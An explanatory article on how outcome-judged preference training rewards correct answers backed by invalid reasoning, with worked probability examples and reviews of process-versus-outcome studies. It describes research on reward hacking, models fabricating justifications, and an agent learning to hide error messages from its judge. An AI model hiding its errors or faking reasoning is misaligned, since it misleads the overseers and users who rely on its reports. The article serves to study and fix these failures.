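# Outcome-judged preference training and invalid reasoning: how judges reward bad arguments, and how to catch them

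## What is outcome-judged preference training, and what makes a justification invalid?

Preference training is a stage in which developers adjust a language model according to judgements of its responses, after the model has learned to predict text. The judge may be a person, another model or a short program. Training is outcome-judged when the judge scores a response by its conclusion, without checking whether the steps support it. Those steps, which may form a proof, a derivation or a paragraph of explanation, are the response's justification. An outcome judge gives full marks to a response with the right conclusion even if its justification is wrong.

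### From verdicts to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The team then sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt and had a contractor rank them. They split each ranking into preference pairs, so nine ranked responses gave 36 pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one the judge prefers. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number predicting the judge's verdict.

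The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over possible responses. It generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like those that score well more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model trained to imitate the contractors.

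Most reward models share an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians. The chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The equation has no term for the judges' reasons, so if judges tend to pick the more confident response, confidence will raise the score.

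The InstructGPT contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes-or-no fields on matters such as made-up facts, harmful advice and failure to follow the instruction. No field covered whether the reasoning supported the conclusion, so a contractor who noticed a bad inference could record it only through the overall rating and the ranking. The omission was sensible at the time, since more than half of the prompts were for free writing or brainstorming.

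Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can serve as its own reward model. A response's implied score depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The mathematics is simpler and training takes less compute, but DPO, like a reward model, is still trained on the judge's verdicts and not on the judge's reasons.

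In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preferences because a program can check the answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this as the same training set-up, with the reward model replaced by a test that gives 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training its reasoning models this way. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. A second reward went to responses that kept their reasoning between designated tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models, in which the policy scores well without doing what the designers wanted.

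Automatic answer checking is the most extreme form of outcome judging. A person comparing two solutions may notice an absurd step before reaching the answer, but a checking program processes only the answer. Training with such a program is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that can mislead newcomers into thinking that the program also verifies the reasoning.

### True, fluent and valid

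A response can have a true conclusion, fluent prose or a valid argument without having the other two. Fluency is how smooth, confident and conventional the justification sounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A justification with many steps is therefore valid when every step follows from what came before.

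The encyclopedia's example of an invalid argument with a true conclusion starts from the premises that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there too, and infers that he is a pope. A Swiss Guard with rooms there would satisfy the premises just as well. The opposite case exists too. If all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices, and the inference is faultless. (Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are also true. In a mathematics problem the premises are mostly whatever the question supplies, so validity does most of the work.)

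Bad arithmetic shows the same thing more clearly. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, since dividing top and bottom by 16 also gives 1/4. But cancelling means removing a common factor, and these 6s are only digits in 10 + 6 and 60 + 4. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

How often does the rule work? Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, give the condition. Write the top number with digits *a* and *b*, and the bottom with digits *b* and *c*. In base ten, striking out the *b* gives the right value only when

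$$(10a + b)\,c = a\,(10b + c)$$

For 16/64, both sides equal 64, but for 12/24, the left side is 48 and the right side is 24. Checking all 720 fractions of this shape with no zeros and at least two different digits shows that only four satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A student who had met only those four would always get the right answer by using the rule.

The same error can be written to sound like a textbook: "The numerator and denominator share a common 6; cancelling it from both gives 1/4, which is already in lowest terms." The last clause is even true. A valid but plodding solution halves the top and bottom of 16/64 four times, going through 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8. An answer checker gives both solutions the same score, but a judge who also rewards good prose might well prefer the invalid one.

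People sometimes let this error pass. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students and waited more than a minute and a half without anyone commenting. This is a single anecdote, and some students may have stayed quiet out of politeness.

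A flawed positive is a response with the right final answer and invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls such responses "false positives" and uses the cancelled sixes to illustrate one type. Because "false positive" also commonly describes a checker's mistake, it helps to have separate terms for judging errors. A judge makes a false acceptance by passing an invalid argument and a false rejection by failing a valid one. An answer checker that passes the cancelled sixes is right about the answer, but its pass is a false acceptance if taken as a verdict on the argument. The same checker makes a false rejection if it fails a valid derivation for ending in 0.25 when the key has 1/4. Each error rate means little without the other, since a judge who failed everything would never make a false acceptance.

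### Where a flawed positive does harm

Invalid reasoning sometimes does no harm. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, grant that where anyone can quickly and reliably check the final answer, the rate of wrong answers is a fairly complete measure of performance. For example, someone who wants to simplify 16/64 and can check the result on a calculator is not harmed if the answer came from cancelling the sixes.

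A flaw in a model's written solution need not carry over to other problems. The model can have a sound general method and write it up badly, or have several methods and use the bad one only now and then. A bad method should fail on other problems, as digit cancelling does on 716 fractions out of 720, but the early measurements did not show this. When Uesato and colleagues tested their models on a different, harder collection of problems, all the models got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of training.

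The harm to readers is more direct. A pupil who asks how to simplify a fraction wants the method and, if shown digit cancelling, will use it on the next exercise. Developers can screen out explanations that end in a wrong answer, but a bad explanation with a right answer passes that screen, which is why Uesato and colleagues measured these cases specifically.

Valid reasoning also matters when the task is to produce an argument, or when nobody yet knows the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a final-answer reward does not apply to theorem proving, where there may be no numerical answer to check. Someone who receives a proposed solution to an open problem can only examine the reasoning, and they have little reason to trust it if the model's training never depended on valid reasoning. The paper also reports that models trained on final answers often accept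 flawed proofs when asked to check them, even where the logical flaws are obvious.

### Outcome against process, 2022 to 2023

The alternative is process judging, in which the judge scores the reasoning steps, either along with the conclusion or instead of it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for it in an April 2022 blog post, "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", and two experimental papers then framed the later debate. Both papers are old for this field, and later sections describe the current state of the debate.

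Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of outcome-based and process-based training in November 2022, using grade-school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. In outcome-based training, the model generated many solutions and then trained on those that reached the right answer. In process-based training, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two methods produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, 23.5% for outcome-based training and 22.3% for process-based. Human annotators then checked the steps of solutions with right answers, and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the process-trained model.

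One of the flawed positives concerned a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The question was how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer of 12.

The gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is uncertain. The first figure ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%, depending on whether both annotators or just one had to spot an error. The two models also differed in more than their judge, since only one had learned from human writing. A cleaner comparison is between the model that had imitated people and the same model after added training on final answers. With that training, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while flawed positives rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change.

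One result in the same paper complicates any simple case against outcome judging. The team trained one reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and another, a process reward model, to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The first model agreed with the human labels on steps more often (85%) than with the answer labels it had trained on (77%). Using it as the training target, instead of checking only the final answer, cut flawed positives from 12.4% to 5.5%. The team suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

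*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) reported a clearer advantage for process judging, using harder, competition-style problems. The OpenAI team paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions up to the first mistake, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct, so one doubtful step lowered the whole score even if the others were good. When the model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time. It beat both a reward model trained on answers and a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

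Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference from the earlier result to scale. They argued that a little process judging does about as well as a lot of outcome judging, and that a lot of process judging does better. In a smaller experiment, they labelled identical sets of solutions in three ways: step by step with their large process reward model, with a single overall verdict from that same model, and by checking the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward models. The single verdict also beat the answer check, which they attributed to its better handling of flawed positives (right answers with wrong reasoning).

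Two features of the study limit what it shows about invalid arguments. First, the team trained only reward models and never used them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment could not show how a policy responds when it is trained to score well with a judge of steps. Second, they graded the selected solutions by final answer, so the 78.2% is itself an outcome-judged figure, and a solution that cancelled the sixes would have counted towards it.

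## How does judging answers and prose reinforce invalid reasoning?

Training can make invalid arguments more common even if the judge never prefers an invalid argument to a valid one. The judge only has to reward right answers without noticing how a response reached them, and a preference for smooth writing makes the problem worse. Simple algebra gives the size of the effect and the conditions under which outcome judging would favour valid reasoning instead.

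### What goes into a judge's score

Suppose a judge's score for a response is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_C\,C + w_F\,F + w_D\,D$$

*C* is 1 if the conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *F* measures fluency. *D*, for detected validity, is 1 if the judge finds no flaw in the reasoning and 0 otherwise, so an invalid argument still gets a 1 if the judge misses its flaw. Each weight *w* is the number of points its term is worth. An answer-checking program gives positive weight only to *C*. People and models acting as judges usually give some weight to *F* as well, whether or not they were asked to. Real judges don't add up points like this, but the sum lets us examine separately three things that a single verdict combines.

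Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers response A to response B is the difference between their scores:

$$w_C(C_A - C_B) + w_F(F_A - F_B) + w_D(D_A - D_B)$$

When both responses have the right answer, the first term is zero. If one of them is invalid and the judge misses the flaw, the third term is also zero, leaving only fluency. If the invalid response's fluency advantage is worth 0.41 points, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in its favor, so the judge picks it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to reward fluency regardless of validity.

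### How the reward changes the mix of responses

The reinforcement learning step maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. This divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and gives the reward less influence.

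This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of response *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so the reward minus β times the logarithm of new over old probability must come to the same constant for every response. Rearranging gives the formula. (Some papers define β the other way round. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses how preference training can make models endorse users'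 false beliefs, a larger β means more optimisation.)

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) also points out that a pure outcome judge gives the same reward to any two responses with the same answer. Its reward therefore gives no reason to shift probability from a response with invalid reasoning to a valid one that reaches the same answer.

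### One hundred responses

For example, 100 responses to a mathematics problem might include 30 with the right answer and a valid argument, 20 with the right answer and an invalid argument, and 50 with a wrong answer. If the 50 wrong responses start from what the question says, each must contain an invalid step, because valid steps from true premises can't reach a false conclusion.

Suppose a right answer multiplies a response's weight by 4. The three groups then weigh 120, 80 and 50, or 250 in total, and dividing each weight by 250 gives the new shares.

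| | Right and valid | Right but invalid | Wrong | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| A right answer counts ×4 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| The same, and fluency counts ×1.5 for invalid responses | 38% | 38% | 24% | 50% |
| A right answer counts ×4, and the judge catches half the flaws | 57% | 19% | 24% | 25% |

In the second row, accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, but flawed positives have also risen, from 20% of responses to 32%. Someone tracking only accuracy would miss this second increase. The reward treats flawed and valid right answers the same, so flawed ones still make up 40% of right answers. Because right answers are now much more common, users will see more bad arguments whose flaws the answer does not reveal.

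The third row adds a judge that prefers fluent prose, in a setting where the invalid responses read better. This is plausible because skipping the hard step can make an argument read more smoothly, though it may not always be true. The weights become 120, 120 and 75. Half of the right answers now rest on invalid reasoning, and accuracy is slightly lower than in the second row because fluent wrong answers also gain weight.

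In the last row, fluency has no effect, but the judge catches the flaw in a flawed positive half the time and, when it does, scores the response like a wrong answer. A flawed positive therefore earns, on average, half the reward of a valid response. The reward is in an exponent, so halving it reduces the multiplier from 4 to its square root, 2, and the weights are 120, 40 and 50.

Even this judge barely shrinks the flawed positives, from 20% of responses to 19%. A group grows whenever its multiplier is above the average multiplier for all responses, and here a judge has to catch about 46% of the flaws just to keep flawed positives at their starting share. False rejections matter as much as false acceptances. If the same judge also failed half of the valid arguments, the weights would be 60, 40 and 50, and flawed positives would again make up 40% of the right answers. What helps is the gap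 between how often the judge fails invalid arguments and how often the judge fails valid ones. (Repeated checks can widen that gap if the checkers miss different flaws.)

More optimisation doesn't remove the problem. Halving β squares the multiplier, from 4 to 16. With a pure outcome judge, the output becomes 56% correct answers with valid reasoning, 38% flawed positives and 6% wrong answers. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and flawed positives approach 40% of the model's output.

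The example leaves out sound reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. *FaithRL* (2026) describes outcome reward as reinforcing lucky guesses and discouraging sound reasoning that ends in a slip. If 10 of the 50 wrong responses were sound except for a copying error in the last line, training with the outcome judge would cut them from 10% to 4% of all responses, while lucky guesses became more common.

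These shares describe the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy to concentrate on fewer outcomes, and that the drift penalty only opposes this push. Two groups with equal rewards therefore need not keep their ratio in practice. The formula gives no reason for the flawed share of right answers to fall, but it doesn't guarantee that the share will stay at 40%.

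### When the prompt already contains the conclusion

Many mathematical tasks state the conclusion and ask for a proof. For example, a request to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational gives a student or a language model the last line of the proof. Every serious attempt ends with the right conclusion, so *C* is 1 for all of them.

Rafailov and colleagues prove a lemma that adding the same reward to every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. In the formula, the added reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, and *Z* cancels it. In a preference pair, the *C* terms cancel. So an outcome judge has no influence here, though it had at least some on the 100 responses above because it penalised wrong answers.

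When every proof reaches the correct conclusion, any reward for fluency alone determines which proofs training favors. Suppose that 60 of 100 proofs of a statement are valid and 40 are invalid, but the invalid ones read better, so training multiplies their weight by 1.5. Both groups then have a weight of 60, and the invalid share rises from 40% to 50%. A developer who tracked only the conclusions would see no change, because all of them were correct from the start.

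Yes-or-no questions are similar to this case. The conclusion isn't in the prompt, but a guess has an even chance of being right, so a right answer is weak evidence that the argument before it is valid.

### Why outcome reward can favour sound methods

The worked example covers only one prompt, but a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A method that training reinforces on one problem therefore tends to appear on others. A sound method should reach the right answer on more problems than an unsound one, so outcome reward could favour the sound method even if nobody reads the steps.

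Digit cancelling is the easy case because it gives the right value for only 4 of the 720 fractions counted in the previous section, while dividing out common factors always works. If a model had to mix the two methods in the same proportions for every fraction, the tilting formula would apply to each method's average reward. Dividing would get the full multiplier of 4, and cancelling would get 1.008 because it is rewarded for only one fraction in 180. But if the training set held only the four fractions that cancelling gets right, both methods would get a multiplier of 4.

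Most shortcuts do better than digit cancelling. One that reaches the right answer on 80% of the training problems gets a multiplier of about 3.0. From equal starting shares, the sound method would end up with 57%, so its advantage would remove the shortcut only slowly. If the shortcut also reads better, with the same factor of 1.5 as before, its multiplier rises to 4.5 and it ends up with the larger share. With these numbers, a fluent shortcut gains on the sound method if it works on more than about 71% of the training problems.

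Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the case for outcome reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They analysed a simplified form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

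Let *q* be the share of responses with valid reasoning, *a* the chance that valid reasoning reaches the right answer, *b* the chance that invalid reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-q\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

Valid reasoning therefore gains under two conditions. It must reach right answers more often than invalid reasoning does (*a* greater than *b*), and rewards must vary within the group, since σ would otherwise be zero. The second condition fails when the prompt supplies the conclusion. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first can fail too, when a model has picked up biases in its earlier training that happen to produce right answers. They say further training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

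The theorem is consistent with both the 100 responses and the worry about them. In that example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 20/70, so valid responses have an average advantage of +1 and invalid ones of −0.43. But the −0.43 averages wrong answers, which get −1, with flawed positives, which get +1, the same as valid responses. So valid reasoning can become more common among all responses while its share of the right answers stays the same. Wen and colleagues did see that share rise in their own training run. Their theorem doesn't imply this rise, but methods shared across problems could explain it.

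How does a single reward at the end reach the individual steps? Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked this out for a simplified model that builds its reasoning by choosing one ready-made operation at each step. Everything depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{final answer passes} \mid \text{the model chooses this operation here})}{P(\text{final answer passes} \mid \text{the model chooses another})}$$

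Training reinforces the operation if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. If, at every step, ρ is above 1 by some fixed margin for the correct operation and below 1 for every wrong one, training converges on the correct chain. The number of updates required grows with the square of the chain's length, which is manageable.

The margin depends on how often a response passes despite a mistake. If a response with one wrong step passes with probability λ times that of a response without it, the margin is at least (1 − λ)/λ. This lower bound falls from 1 to 0.11 as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the bound on training time becomes five times longer. A model that is good at recovering from its own bad steps, or at reaching the right answer despite them, therefore gets a weaker signal to stop making them.

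In the worst case, the signal almost vanishes. Barzilai and colleagues considered a task where the model must multiply together a hidden subset of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1. Any wrong subset gives the right result half the time, and choosing correctly for one number helps only if all the other choices are correct too. If the model starts by choosing at random, the margin is therefore 1/2^(d−1), or about one in half a million when *d* is 20. They think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, because wrong steps usually lower the chance of a right answer.

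The starting model also matters, as one of their small examples shows. The prompt is the symbol 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the model adds two more symbols. Adding 1 twice always passes, adding 2 twice passes only when the prompt is 1, and mixed pairs never pass. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability *p* at each step. Writing 1 passes if the other symbol is also 1, which has probability *p*. Writing 2 passes if the other symbol is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − *p*)/2. These are equal when *p* is one third. If the model starts above that, training leads it to always write 1, which gets a perfect score. If it starts below, training leads it to always write 2, which passes only half the time, because a good first step gets no reward when the model can't yet follow it with a good second step.

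Barzilai and colleagues left out the drift penalty and trained only on responses that passed. Their exact thresholds therefore wouldn't carry over to a real language model, though the dependence on the starting model probably would.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the opposite result from different assumptions. It shows that outcome training favours shortcuts if they already predict the reward on the training problems and are much easier to learn. Whether sound methods have enough of an advantage is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the model and the problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from experiments that outcome reward alone does not ensure reasoning that would lead an outside checker to the same answer.

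### Ties and small bonuses

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats the missing check on reasoning as an incomplete reward. The true reward is the training reward plus a missing part, which here would be credit for valid steps. Suppose the trained policy reaches a point where some next move is as good as any by the training reward and would lead to more of the missing reward than the policy's usual behaviour. Xu proves that the policy then falls short of the best achievable true reward, even if it maximises the training reward perfectly. Xu calls such a policy a "clever slacker". Examples are a model that gets the facts right but ignores the requested format, and a model that guesses or recalls an answer and then makes up a justification for it.

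The result follows almost directly from its assumptions. It doesn't show that a model will choose the made-up justification, because the training reward scores honest derivation and fabrication equally. Xu's more useful result is that when two moves are tied, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one the only best move. A policy that always takes the best move then switches completely, which is the "cliff" in the paper's title.

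With the drift penalty, a small bonus for invalid responses changes the model's behaviour gradually instead of abruptly, and the size of the change depends on β. Suppose a right answer earns one point, so that the multiplier of 4 corresponds to a β of about 0.72. If invalid responses also earn a fluency bonus of 0.01 points, the share of right answers that rest on invalid reasoning rises from 40% to 40.3%. With a β of 0.001, the same bonus raises it above 99.99%. When β is this small, optimisation is strong, and a preference too slight for the judge to notice can determine whether the model writes valid or invalid arguments.

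The same sensitivity could also favour valid reasoning, and Xu recommends small extra rewards to steer models. A bonus of 0.01 points for valid reasoning would be just as decisive if the judge could detect validity and no larger fluency bonus favoured flawed arguments. Without any bonus, the rewards tie, and the drift penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, including its proportion of flawed arguments.

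### Judges who see only part of what matters

So far we have assumed that the judge misses flaws at a fixed rate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled why a judge misses flaws and what a policy learns as a result. Their judge cares about what actually happened but sees only part of it, so it forms beliefs about the rest and scores each case by its expected value under those beliefs. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it is otherwise ideal. Standard training assumes the judge saw everything, so the reward it learns and optimises is how good a response looks to the judge.

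Their examples concern an AI agent that installs software while the judge reads a log. In one, the agent can hide any error messages from an installation. A judge who sees no message can't tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or never took place. If the judge thinks hidden failures are rare enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the judge finds tiresome to read. If the judge is too suspicious when there is no message, training teaches the agent to produce the long log anyway.

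Lang and colleagues define both failures through the judge's errors. A case's overestimation error is how much better it looks to the judge than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Each is zero when the judge doesn't make that error. A trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the truly best policy and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse than the best policy and has a lower average underestimation error, meaning that it gives up real value to make a good impression.

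Their main theorem is that, if the same events always look the same to the judge, at least one of the two must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not the truly best one. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The result covers DPO as well as training with a separate reward model.

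The theorem's mathematics requires only that different things can look the same to the judge. The theorem concerns information the judge never receives, but even with the whole text of a proof, a hurried judge often can't tell a valid step from an invalid one. Suppose a valid proof is worth 1 and an invalid proof 0. A short valid proof has a hard step in the middle, and the judge, unsure about that step, is 80% confident in the proof. An invalid proof glosses over the same step, and the judge is 90% confident in it. Training on these scores favours the invalid proof, whose overestimation error is 0.9, so this is deceptive inflation.

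A more suspicious judge gives only 50% to any proof with a step they can't follow. A valid but bloated proof that spells out every triviality then does best, if the judge values it at 0.8 after allowing for the wasted reading time. This is overjustification, and it is a much better failure for someone worried about invalid arguments, because the proof is at least valid.

Training can sometimes correct for the judge's limited view. Lang and colleagues assumed that the training system knew exactly what the judge would believe after each observation and had unlimited comparisons. In a small test with four settings, a learner that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. The standard method found it in none. But knowing the judge's beliefs isn't always enough. In the first software example, a successful installation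 looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so even unlimited comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. The same would hold for a valid and an invalid proof that a judge reads in exactly the same way. To distinguish them, the judge would have to see something new, such as the missing details of the step that both proofs skip.

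## What happens when training rewards only the final answer?

The formula for the best policy predicts that rewarding only the answer will make right answers more common without changing the proportion of them that rest on invalid reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to mathematics problems from three openly available models and had another model, Qwen3-32B, look for unreliable reasoning in those with the right answer. It found unreliable reasoning in between 20% and 40% of them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding right answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, while the share of its right answers with unreliable reasoning stayed near 30%.

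The team also ran what they call a simulated experiment, sorting problems by how often a model solved them and treating the mostly solved ones as a late stage of learning. Flawed positives were common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. But this compares hard problems with easy ones at a single moment, so it doesn't show that training removes the flaws.

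### Six kinds of flawed positive

Mang and colleagues examined what the flaws look like. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems, rewarding only the final answer, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions and revised the list. In the human labels, 152 of the model's 403 right answers (38%) were flawed positives, within the range Ding and colleagues found.

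| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it even for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 when x is really 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
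| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral when looking for the largest area; the largest one is | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the sum of top and bottom, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |

All six are invalid, but they are not equally serious. One extra line would fix the division by x, but a miracle step has no argument behind it. A figure such as 38% therefore depends on how strict the checker is.

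Some of the coincidences are elaborate. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the horizontal axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the vertical axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model reversed the three operations correctly but counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right, but for a reason the model never gave. One round takes (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, 2 − *y*), so two rounds return every point to where it was, and undoing two rounds has the same effect as undoing six.

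### Where does the right answer come from?

When a model's derivation fails but its answer is right, it must have got the answer some other way. Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer, with no reasoning, and kept its top 64 candidates for each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flawed positive.

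Blind guessing can't explain this. Answers on one of the benchmarks, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely contributor. The model's original training text may have included the question and its answer, leaving the model able to recall the answer but not the derivation. Rewarding the answer would then reinforce the recall.

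They acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation. A model that can produce an answer without reasoning may not have done so when it wrote its solution, and it may have had a rough method for narrowing down the candidates. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which is as consistent with a rough estimate or partial memory as with clean recall.

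The team also tested four leading models of September 2025 on 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Each model made one attempt per problem, and people checked the results. Flawed positives made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

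One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$$

Claude found the right pair by trial, reported that some other pairs had failed, and declared that there was only one solution. That is true, but a proof has to rule out every other pair. One way is to use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32*ab*, with equality only when *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1.

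The team deliberately chose problems with known unsound routes to the answer, so these rates don't apply to ordinary problems. They also noted that o4-mini tended to skip steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate. Newer models have replaced all four. Still, the test shows that flawed positives weren't confined to small models.

### Does answer-only reward also increase correct reasoning?

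Researchers also debate whether answer-only training improves reasoning at all. The debate centers on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but the starting model overtook it once K reached the hundreds. The researchers concluded that the training adds no reasoning that the starting model can't already produce. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines single attempts and attributes the gains mainly to finishing within the length limit and answering more reliably, and only rarely to solving new problems.

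Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K counts flawed positives as successes. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are right. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a model gets the right answer once in 100 attempts, and only one in 100 of those right answers has sound reasoning. In 1,024 attempts, it will almost certainly produce a right answer, but it has only about a 10% chance of producing one with sound reasoning.

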